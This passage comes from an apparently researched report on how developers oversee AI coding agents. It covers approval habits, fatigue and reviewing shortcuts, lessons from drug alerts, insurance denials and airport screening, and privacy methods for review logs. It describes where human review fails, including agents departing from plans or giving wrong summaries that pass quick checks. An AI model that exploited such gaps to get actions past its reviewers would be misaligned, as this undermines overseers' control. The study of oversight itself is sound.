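The researchers found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance, a measure of how widely the ratings spread, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. Knowing whose agent it is therefore helps much more in predicting how much freedom it has than knowing whether it is writing tests or handling security.

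This doesn't prove that developers ignore stakes. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and each developer's own way of varying autonomy between activities. One developer may be strict about security and relaxed about documentation, and another the reverse, each for good reasons. The 2.1% shows only that developers share no strong pattern across activities. Activities are also a crude measure of stakes, because testing can mean a harmless check on a laptop or a trial run against a live payment system.

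*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of how much AI autonomy developers would accept, found something similar. It analysed written answers from 448 developers at Microsoft. The type of task, the developer's feelings about it and a few personal traits together explained 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. Also accounting for each developer's general level of acceptance raised this to 49%.

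Developers accepted much less AI autonomy for design and planning than for writing code. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. But accountability had no detectable effect on whether they would let AI go ahead without their sign-off, which is the choice that matters most for a review gate.

In Wu's survey, developers who gave the agent more freedom also tended to approve actions without a close look more often. This held for 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type, and greater freedom wasn't associated with more use of any safeguard. One likely reason is that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project, so a developer who picks a relaxed mode for convenience gets it for the dangerous steps too.

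Developers can require approval for an agent's actions without closely reviewing what they approve. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April, 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. The company concluded that human review "remains the gold standard". In Wu's sample, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions and 64% often approved something without close review, so at least 27% did both.

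### When developers say they look more closely

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked more directly about risk. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then turned recurring answers into a survey that 115 people completed. The 107 who had noticed permission requests, or weren't sure, answered the questions about them:

| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
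|---|---|
| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They pay more attention when the work is important or risky | 70.1% |
| They check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim permission requests | 33.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They pay less attention once an agent has proved reliable | 31.8% |
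| They approve requests by default | 20.6% |

In the interviews, developers described how their attention fades. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another had three hours to deliver some work and read none of the code, only testing that it ran. Deadlines are a particular problem because they can reduce attention when the stakes are high. For example, an engineer repairing a payment system during an outage is under pressure to hurry, and a wrong command would be especially harmful.

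Developers can pay more attention to risky requests and still become less careful over time. Given the percentages, at least 11 of the 107 respondents must have said both that they check write and delete requests more carefully and that they have become less careful over time. Such a developer might once have spent 20 seconds on a deletion and 10 on a file search, but now spend four seconds on the deletion and one on the search. The deletion still gets more attention, but perhaps not enough for the developer to notice that the request names the wrong folder.

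The 70.1% who said they adjust to risk also said only that they review more closely when the risk is higher. The survey didn't measure how much more closely, or what they count as risky. Some may have given this answer because few people would want to tell a researcher that they treat a production database like a scratch file.

### Shortcuts for deciding what to check

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and let them explain what oversight meant to them. The developers described four kinds of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent run, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly. They talked most about reviewing the result.

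Some set the level of review by project. One was content to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype built for a demonstration. Another, describing serious software that other teams depended on, read and approved every line. When there was too much to read, though, developers used four shortcuts:

| What the developer relies on | What they take it to show | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's plan | The agent did what the plan describes | The agent departs from the plan or adds something to it |
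| Passing tests | The code is correct | The tests don't cover the mistake |
| A quick look at the output, summary or explanation | Any serious problem would stand out | The code looks plausible, or the summary is wrong |
| The agent's judgement in unfamiliar areas, sometimes backed by a second agent | The agent's approach is sound | The agent is wrong, or both agents make the same mistake |

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and for routine work that seems right. A shortcut that takes a tenth of the time of a full review and catches half as many errors catches five times as many per minute. But developers choose what to check by how easy it is to check. Passing tests are quick to read whether the code affects a font or a refund, and they are weak evidence against silent defects.

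Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is the hardest shortcut to defend, because developers check less where they are least able to notice mistakes in other ways. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". A review record would show a complete review, and only the developer could reveal that it did little to check the code.

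These interviews are more than a year old, so the developers were working with much weaker agents than today's. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The shortcuts may be just as common now that agents produce more to read, but the study can't show how common they were at the time.

### Whether both accounts can be true

Developers say they adjust their reviewing to the risk, but those with the riskiest work report approving less carefully than others do. Both findings can be accurate, because Salerno's respondents compared their own behaviour across situations, while Wu's results compare different people.

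Suppose two developers each answer 100 prompts. One works on heart monitors, where 90 of the prompts are high-stakes, and closely reads 50% of those and 30% of the routine ones. The other works on a video game, where 10 are high-stakes, and closely reads 90% of those and 70% of the routine ones. Both can truthfully say they take more care when the stakes are higher, but together they closely read 54 of the 100 high-stakes prompts and 66 of the 100 routine ones.

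The combined figures matter more for preventing harm, because the developers' good intentions don't help much if most of the dangerous prompts go to the person with the more relaxed habits. A company in this position would gain more by changing that person's gate or workload than by reminding everyone to be careful with risky commands.

Developers probably also overstate somewhat how much they adjust their attention to risk. People have a reason to exaggerate their care and little reason to invent carelessness, so the 64% who admit to approving without close review are more believable than the 70.1% who say they pay more attention to risky work. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, people's approvals followed the stakes only loosely. Most likely, developers do look modestly harder at actions that seem dangerous, but their usual level of attention is set largely by habit.

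Developers' preferences about when to review track the stakes more closely than their reported behavior does. In Wu's survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. But when asked why they step in, 65% chose the agent misunderstanding the task or heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% chose a risky or destructive command. The gap may partly reflect that misunderstandings are more common than dangerous commands.

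### What self-report adds, and where it fails

Developers can explain their decisions, including ones that look reckless in a log, such as approving a deletion in two seconds. One of Salerno's interviewees relied on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable, and 82.2% of her survey respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Someone labelling the stakes from the command alone would not know whether there were backups or whether the environment was isolated.

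Developers can also describe work that a log doesn't record. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects and then asked them to draw how they supervised. The developers distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it, which could mean planning another task or watching YouTube. A log would look the same whether they were monitoring or waiting. They also did much of their checking during planning, before the agent had done anything that might need approval.

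In the same study, developers forgot some steps even though they drew their diagrams straight after the task, and the researchers found the missing steps in the recordings. Wu's respondents had to summarise a month in which they may have answered hundreds of prompts, and approvals that people barely notice at the time are especially easy to forget.

People also misjudge how they review. In the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, many participants said they had examined code with an AI label more thoroughly, when they had only looked at it for longer. Others said the label didn't change their approach, but they still gave the labelled code extra attention. The programmers in Dissanayake's experiment who felt confident about defective code made a related mistake.

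Self-image affects answers about the quality of work too. *A Large Scale Survey of Motivation in Software Development* (2024) compared developers' answers with their GitHub activity. Seventy-nine percent considered their code high quality, yet this group devoted a larger share of its commits to fixing bugs than 81% of GitHub developers did. Those who called themselves productive made slightly fewer commits a day than those who didn't. Both measures are rough, since a careful developer may find more bugs to fix, but they give little reason to take developers' claims of careful reviewing at face value.

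The form of the question also affects the answers. Almost half of Salerno's interviewees said they understood agents' behaviour only partly or not at all, whereas 73% of her survey respondents claimed to understand it fully. An interview gives people more time than a multiple-choice question to discover what they don't know.

None of these samples represents developers in general. Salerno relied on professional contacts, social media and volunteers, who may have unusually strong opinions about permissions. Wu surveyed only current users of agents, leaving out people who had stopped using them.

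Wu's screening may also have removed some of the developers who review least carefully. To keep out bots and careless answers, her team excluded all 251 responses from the social media group that took less than 13 minutes. Many were probably fraudulent, but a real developer who rushes through a survey may well rush through permission prompts too. In that case, the true share who approve actions without close review would be higher than 64%.

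A company could reduce the memory problem by asking developers about a prompt a few minutes after they answer it, then comparing their account with the log. It could ask about only a small sample of prompts, because each question interrupts the developer again.

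## What review records showed in medicine, insurance and airport security

Doctors, insurance reviewers and airport screeners were checking computer output long before coding agents existed, and outsiders have examined records of that checking in all three fields. Some of these outsiders judged decisions one at a time or knew in advance which answers were right. Both are rare in research on agents' logs.

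### Drug alerts that doctors override

When a doctor prescribes electronically, software compares the order with the patient's allergies, other medicines, age and kidney function, and shows an alert if it finds a possible problem. The doctor can change the order or go ahead anyway. Hospitals call going ahead an override. An overridden drug alert corresponds to an approved permission prompt, because in both cases someone saw a message and let the action proceed. Overriding an agent means nearly the reverse.

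Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. A high override rate does not necessarily mean negligence. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors also checked overrides against published guidelines and the patient's chart, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. Doctors who overrode alerts commonly explained that they would monitor the patient, or that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble.

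The override rate reveals little even within a single study. The review includes these results from a study of outpatients by Nanji and colleagues:

| Reason for the alert | Alerts that doctors overrode | Overrides that experts judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |
| Interaction between drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
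| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but the kidney alerts led to about eleven times as many inappropriate overrides, a difference that could not be seen from the override rates.

Even doctors who override drug-interaction alerts unusually often may be right most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at 24,849 of these alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers picked the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and drew eight overrides at random from each. Of these 496 overrides, 338 (68.2%) were appropriate. Some of the other 158 involved drug combinations that raised the risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

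Many alerts don't need a response. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022), reviewers examined 382 alerts, including 182 that doctors had not overridden, and found 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. If that share held for every alert of this kind, a doctor who made no mistakes would override about 93% of them. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts is probably higher for other drugs.

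Expert raters within each study in the review agreed closely, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97, but the share of drug interaction overrides they judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies. For outpatients from 2009 to 2011, Nanji's team reported 12% and *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reported 68%. The samples differed, and each team wrote its own criteria. A high kappa shows that two raters applied the same criteria consistently, but another team might have chosen different ones. A company that has engineers grade old approvals would need to publish its criteria along with the grades.

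### Whether doctors heed the serious alerts

Some evidence suggests that doctors respond much more to alerts with a higher severity level. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports how often each level of alert at one specialist hospital led to an interception, meaning that the prescription didn't go through as written:

| Level of alert | Number of alerts | Share that led to an interception |
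|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

Pooling the levels gives an interception rate of 33%, which doesn't match the rate at any level. If mandatory alerts are hard to bypass, their rate may reflect the software more than anyone's attention. The difference between warnings and reminders is more informative, but it reflects the level the hospital assigned, which doesn't always match how much is at stake. Prescriptions for an inappropriate condition were more likely to go through because the hospital had downgraded those alerts to reminders.

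Severity made no visible difference at another hospital. In a study from late 2013 that Poly and colleagues include, doctors overrode 96% of alerts about major drug interactions and 95.6% of those listed simply as drug interactions. Doctors there may have stopped distinguishing between alerts, or the "major" label may have been unreliable. Such labels can be wrong. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), two pharmacists checked 647 alerts, nearly all of them high-severity, and found that 17.3% had inappropriate content. Some warned of dangerous potassium levels from products that contain very little potassium.

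A high volume of alerts probably makes it harder for doctors to respond selectively. Two Saudi hospitals generated 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Doctors overrode 95% of the alerts, with no reason recorded in 37.7% of cases. In this study, the experts most often objected to overrides of drug-allergy alerts, which doctors in Nanji's study had handled well. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors miss the alerts that matter.

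Hospitals can also find out what happened to the patient. Only five of the 23 studies examined harm from drugs, although the purpose of the alerts is to prevent it. Poly and colleagues list all five as finding an increase in harm linked to inappropriate overrides.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna, a large US health insurer, used a system called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") to compare the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. When the two didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the denial. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described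 approving denials in batches: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Cigna called the report misleading. It said that PxDx covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, paid 94% of the claims it checked automatically, and produced less than 1% of the company's claims as denials. It added that patients had already received the treatment and that their doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company also said that a physician reviewed each mismatched claim individually and received no more than 50 at a time. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information.

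The number of denials limits the reading time even without the disputed average. One doctor's scorecard listed 121,000 denials in the first two months of 2022. If that doctor did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, the longest possible average was:

40 × 8 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 121,000 claims ≈ 9.5 seconds per claim

This assumes that the scorecard counts denials, as former Cigna doctors told ProPublica it did. Nobody can read 121,000 patient files at that pace, but a few seconds may be enough to confirm that a diagnosis isn't on a list. Time per case can prove that a review wasn't thorough, but whether a quick review was adequate depends on what the reviewer was supposed to decide.

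An average also doesn't show how the time was divided. A doctor who studies one claim for 50 seconds and signs 49 others in the next 10 averages 1.2 seconds per claim, the same as a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each. A fast denial isn't necessarily wrong, either. To estimate how many were wrong, someone would have to re-examine a random sample. Appeals are a poor substitute because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who appealed, a physician with a $350 bill for a vitamin D test, won when an outside reviewer found the test medically necessary.

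Some of the patients sued. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California considered insurance plans that promised that a medical director would decide. The judge ruled that Cigna couldn't keep that promise by letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't oversee the software. The court had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so it made no finding about how long the doctors actually took.

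The same order dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits. It also held that three of the six plaintiffs couldn't challenge the use of PxDx, because Cigna sends a separate letter for every PxDx denial and had sent them none. Their challenge failed partly because the records identified which process had made each decision. Similarly, a developer checking whether a person or a standing rule approved a deletion would depend on the source field in the agent's log.

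According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides in the case were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, and the trial was due to start in November 2027. HealthLeaders reports that the ProPublica article also led to a House committee investigation and a Senate inquiry into the use of algorithms to deny claims.

Signing off quickly on claims for cheap tests can be a reasonable use of attention. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial the ordinary way can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests. But deciding to put a test on the PxDx list matters much more than deciding any one claim, because a mistake would affect thousands of patients. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test in 2014, it estimated that this would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. An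 allow rule for an agent similarly applies to many commands, so a few minutes spent narrowing the rule may prevent more harm than the same time spent reading individual commands.

Tracking time can also discourage careful review. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on coverage decisions. Debby Day, a former medical director, said her bosses cared more about speed than accuracy. In one case, she noticed that a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Correcting the file avoided an almost certain denial, but a record of minutes per case would show only that the review took longer.

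### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airport security records routinely include cases with known answers, which the hospital and insurance records lack. Threat image projection (TIP) software occasionally adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, bomb or other prohibited item to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat, and the software records whether they caught the added item. Screeners also get feedback, which they would otherwise seldom get because real weapons are rare.

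The US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing the system at checkpoints in 2000, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). The UK regulates the provision of TIP for cabin baggage, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. QinetiQ, a supplier, has supported the British programme for more than 20 years.

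TIP partly addresses the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets. One explanation is that people who almost never see a threat demand stronger evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, separates this caution from the ability to tell threats from harmless items:

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ converts a score on the standard bell curve into a probability, d′ is the reviewer's ability to tell threats from harmless bags, and c is their reluctance to raise an alarm. With d′ = 2 and c = 0, a screener catches 84% of threats and wrongly flags 16% of harmless bags. If threats are so rare that the screener becomes more reluctant and c rises to 1, the screener catches only 50% and wrongly flags 2%. The screener is equally skilled but misses about three times as many threats. A falling false-alarm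 rate can therefore be a warning sign, although in a log it would look like fewer unnecessary rejections.

Planting threats makes them less rare, which may make screeners more willing to report one. Threat image projection (TIP) therefore changes the behaviour it measures. If an airport plants an item in one bag in 50, the catch rate describes screeners who expect a threat about every 50 bags, and the airport can't use it to find out how they would do without TIP. A company that planted dangerous prompts for a month and then stopped would have the same problem, since its developers might become less alert afterwards.

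TIP records also show fatigue. In a study described by CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, screeners' catch rate fell by 2% after ten minutes when the workload was high, then fell faster later in the shift. The EU lets screeners examine images for only 20 minutes at a time, though *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a doctoral dissertation, notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. The 2% drop is much smaller than the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, but screeners are trained for the task.

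The accuracy of these measurements depends on the planted images. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger point out that some of the images look artificial, and they tested the effect on security officers. If screeners learn to recognise a badly inserted gun by its edges, their catch rate will overstate how many real guns they would find. The planted items also have to represent the threats an airport faces, and some are harder to spot because of their angle or the clutter around them.

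Scoring individual screeners also takes a lot of data. If a screener catches 16 of 20 planted items, the measured catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 92%. If an airport ranked its staff on 20 images each, the ranking would mostly reflect chance, so researchers recommend pooling results over longer periods.

### Using these methods on agents

A company could copy the hospital studies by drawing 500 approved high-stakes actions at random and having two experienced engineers judge each one from the session record. At five minutes per action for each engineer, this would take about 83 hours of work in total. The company would learn what share of the approvals were mistakes, but not the catch rate. It would be best to withhold the outcomes at first, because an approval looks more careless once the engineer knows that the action deleted a database.

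The comparison with medicine is weakest in whose decision is being reviewed. A drug alert concerns a decision that the doctor has already made and may have thought about for some time, whereas a permission prompt concerns a command that the agent chose and the developer may never have considered. A two-second override of an alert is therefore easier to defend than a two-second approval of an unfamiliar command. Drug alerts also appear because a rule found something suspicious, while many permission prompts appear only because that type of action requires permission. Developers would therefore be expected to approve a higher share of prompts than the share of alerts doctors override, even if both groups are equally careful.

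Cigna's doctors were in a position more like that of a developer approving an agent's commands, since software proposed a decision and a person signed it. But the doctors reviewed claims for a short list of procedures, usually under written policies. An agent can request almost anything, so a review time that is ample for one command may be far too short for the next. The person who approves an agent's command also often suffers if it goes wrong, whereas a wrong denial mainly harmed the patient.

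Errors are easiest to define in airport security, because a gun in a cabin bag is prohibited whatever the passenger intended. Whether an AI agent is wrong to delete a folder depends on what the developer asked for, so actions planted to test reviewers have to fit the task in progress. An airport can reuse the same image of a gun in thousands of bags, but developers would soon recognise a repeated test command.

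## Privacy limits on recording and publishing review behaviour

A log detailed enough to show whether people review higher-stakes actions more carefully also contains information that people want to keep private. In the double-charging example, `refund.sql` may list customers' names and what they paid. The log also shows that the developer approved the script in two seconds, which they may have to explain to a manager. The command that ran the script may reveal how the company's payment system works.

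Customers are safest if this log contains no file contents. The developer may want the contents kept, since they could show that the script was short and a quick approval was reasonable, but may not want their own name and reading time recorded with them. The company wants enough detail to trace mistakes and doesn't want competitors to see any of it.

### What redaction removes

Claude Code's telemetry export leaves out most content by default. According to Anthropic, prompt text, tool input details and the content that tools return must each be turned on separately. The agent's replies have their own setting, but unless a company sets it, turning on prompt logging also turns on reply logging. Events carry user and session identifiers whether or not content is logged, and include an email address when staff sign in through a company gateway.

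These defaults protect customers better than they protect developers. When traces are on and content is off, an employer could rank developers by how quickly they decide without knowing whether the fastest one was approving test runs or deletions. A study of whether reviewers give more attention to higher-stakes actions instead needs the stakes recorded and the names removed.

In June 2026, the events exported from Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, always included prompts, tool inputs and the user's email address once an administrator had turned on the export. Anthropic left the filtering to customers. Companies may also be able to get this kind of content in other ways. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports that since August a separate Anthropic service has returned full transcripts of Claude Code sessions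 run on developers' own machines.

There are good reasons to redact tool inputs and results. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, had agents carry out tasks for 1,000 invented people, then gave four language models only the records of the tool calls. The models correctly inferred 26% of the people's attributes, compared with 18% by guessing from what is generally common. Most of the useful evidence came from the inputs and results rather than the names and order of the tools. Even with the full records, the models recovered only 35 of 16,000 specific identifiers.

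Redaction can also remove the evidence a researcher needs and still leave people identifiable. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested this on agent workflows with invented customers, where faults included fetching the wrong customer's records. They prepared the same logs in different ways and measured how many of 210 faults a diagnostic program could put right, and how often a matching program could identify the customer in 240 runs:

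| Version of the log | Faulty runs with correct final output | Customer uniquely identified |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns such as email addresses removed | 140 of 210 | 225 of 240 |
| Identifying fields removed | 140 of 210 | 221 of 240 |
| Identities replaced by the answer to "do these records belong to the requested customer?" | 210 of 210 | 0 of 240 |

Pattern removal protected privacy poorly because it missed encoded identifiers. The last version did well because the software made the comparison before removing the names. However, anyone who already knew how many records each customer had could still identify the customer from the row counts alone in 97 of the 240 runs, until Xu and colleagues removed those counts too.

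The same idea would suit review logs. Software on the developer's machine could read the full command, label it "irreversible, affects live customers", and export only the label and the decision. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) proposes a local-first design for coding agents because their records contain private source code, passwords and unreleased features. But someone has to choose the labels in advance. Xu and colleagues tried a second, independently written diagnostic program, which succeeded on 39 of 42 faults with the precomputed answers and on all 42 with consistent pseudonyms. Similarly, a researcher who disagreed with the company's definition of high stakes could not apply a different one, because the export would not include the commands.

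Researchers who publish agent records sometimes remove all the text. *TraceLab* (2026), a dataset for studying the computing load of coding agents, replaces identities with pseudonyms and keeps only character counts, token usage and times. Others can use these data to measure how long an agent waited for its user, but can't tell whether the user was considering a file search or a payment.

### How Clio summarises conversations nobody reads

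Anthropic's usage studies take another approach, in which a model reads the conversations so that researchers don't have to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the method, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. Suppose a researcher asks why users stopped the agent:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and writes a short answer that leaves out private details, such as "the user corrected a database query".
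2. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, then groups the ones that are close.
3. The software drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.

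For multiple-choice questions, the software counts the answers. "Private" covers organisations as well as people, so a description that identified a particular 15-person business would fail the check.

In the original tests of Clio, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the groups produced from 5,000 conversations. In 2026, testers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from a set of results Anthropic planned to publish, and identified none. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used invented medical chats on a local copy of Clio to show that layered protections without a formal guarantee can still leak private details. Anthropic considers the threat impractical, and Kairouz helped to develop a rival method, but it is still true that a test that finds no leak doesn't prove that none is possible.

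Clio's privacy protections depend on what Anthropic is using it for. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that employees cannot access raw conversations. But when Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts. Anthropic may therefore still see a dangerous use that is too rare to appear in published research.

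### Differential privacy with a small example

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what published results can reveal about one person, usually by adding random noise to them. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ only in one person's data. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for every possible set of results R:

P(M(D) is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in R)

A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 0.5, one person's data can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely.

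Suppose a company plants one dangerous command for each of 20 developers, and 12 approve it. Changing one developer's answer changes the count by at most 1, so the standard method adds noise with a scale of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. This noise is between −6 and +6 about 95% of the time. The published count would usually be between 6 and 18, so readers would learn almost nothing about how careful the team is. If 1,200 of 2,000 developers approved the command, the same noise would usually move the published rate from 60% by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

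The company must also decide whether to protect each prompt or each developer. If it protects each prompt at ε = 0.5, a developer who answered 50 prompts has an overall ε of 25, which permits a ratio of about 72 billion and is no real protection. Protecting each developer at the same ε would require 50 times as much noise in a count that includes up to 50 prompts per person.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a differentially private alternative to Clio, and Google has since used this method on real data. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images with a total ε of at most 0.04. The privacy guarantee covered single conversations rather than people. They still dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations, and the noise added for privacy prevented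 precise comparisons of how people worded their requests.

Those were chatbot conversations. For agents, *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes differentially private ways to retrieve documents and to create artificial data for an agent to search. Both protect what an agent reads, not the record of who approved its actions. The main techniques stand as follows:

| Technique | Use with agent data | What a study of review loses |
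|---|---|---|
| Redaction by default | In use, in Claude Code's export | The stakes of most commands |
| Removing all text | In use, in *TraceLab* | The stakes of every action |
| Opt-in samples | In use, in SWE-chat and some of Anthropic's studies | Users who decline |
| Model-written summaries with minimum group sizes | In use, in Anthropic's studies | Rare uses, and the chance to check labels |
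| Labels computed before export | Tested on invented customers | Any definition of stakes not chosen in advance |
| Differential privacy | Used for chatbots, proposed for some agent data | Precision in small groups |

### How these limits bend the findings

Minimum group sizes hide uses that only a few organisations share, however frequent those uses are. Suppose the minimum is 25 customers. If agents at eight hospitals adjust drug pumps 60,000 times a month and agents at 3,000 small firms send 60,000 meeting reminders, only the reminders appear in the results. High-stakes uses may be especially likely to be hidden, because few organisations run drug pumps or power stations. Anthropic acknowledges in its February study that tasks performed by only a few customers will not appear.

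Anthropic sometimes merges small groups instead of dropping them, so a few high-risk actions can be hidden in an average that looks harmless. It also plans to raise its minimums substantially in future studies, which will protect users better but hide more of these cases.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by asking a fixed question about every action, such as whether it was reversible, and adding up the answers across all uses. In Anthropic's February sample, about 8,000 actions appeared irreversible. If nobody was involved in 5% of them, that would be 400 actions, probably from enough customers for Anthropic to publish the figure. Privacy is therefore unlikely to be why Anthropic didn't report how often people checked irreversible actions. OpenAI tracks how often Codex users override the automated reviewer but doesn't publish the rate. Privacy is unlikely to be the reason there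 either, since a single company-wide percentage would identify no one.

Commercial secrecy is a more plausible obstacle. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies face competitive pressure not to release usage data, because rivals could use it to learn about their customers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes one way to reduce this secrecy, a pilot in which three outside groups chose their own questions and could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. The company kept the right to review the work for accuracy, user privacy, its own confidential information, and details that could help people break its rules. It altered or removed under 5% of the categories in each study and told the researchers why.

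Opt-in samples create a different bias. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the Claude Code data in that pilot came only from individual subscribers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, who probably include many of the banks and hospitals where mistakes do the most harm. The SWE-chat developers whom Baumann and colleagues studied are probably even less typical, since they agreed to make their sessions public.

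Even a large opt-in sample can be unrepresentative. If 20% of users opt in and closely read half of their high-stakes prompts, the rate for all users could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, assuming everyone answers the same number of prompts. To narrow that range, a company needs to know something about the users who declined. It could learn this without reading their sessions, for example by comparing the two groups' approval rates and waiting times.

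Checking a model's labels is also hard when nobody can read the conversations. In the pilot, researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare each answer with the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic removed all results for one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the model.

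Anthropic warns that if a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will supply one even when there is nothing to base it on. Questions about how carefully someone reviewed an action are particularly vulnerable to this. Claude might, for example, infer from a short reply that the user checked a command carelessly. Such questions should therefore allow "can't tell" as an answer. Clio's published accuracy of 94% is for sorting invented conversations by topic. The original tests didn't cover judgements about behaviour, so the figure doesn't show how reliable those judgements would be.

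Because Anthropic can't reliably link API requests into sessions, it also can't follow what happens after an action, such as whether someone noticed a wrong payment and reversed it. It therefore can't calculate a catch rate that includes later corrections. *Tracing the Messy Middle* points out that common logging tools don't link sessions across agents by default either, so a developer who answers 40 prompts in Claude Code and 40 in Cursor looks like two people who answered 40 each, and any fatigue from the combined load is easy to miss.

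Better linking would make these measurements possible but would also expose more about users. When Duan and colleagues linked each fictional person's travel, health, shopping and career tasks, the models' success at inferring attributes rose from 26% to 33%.

### The law on monitoring reviewers

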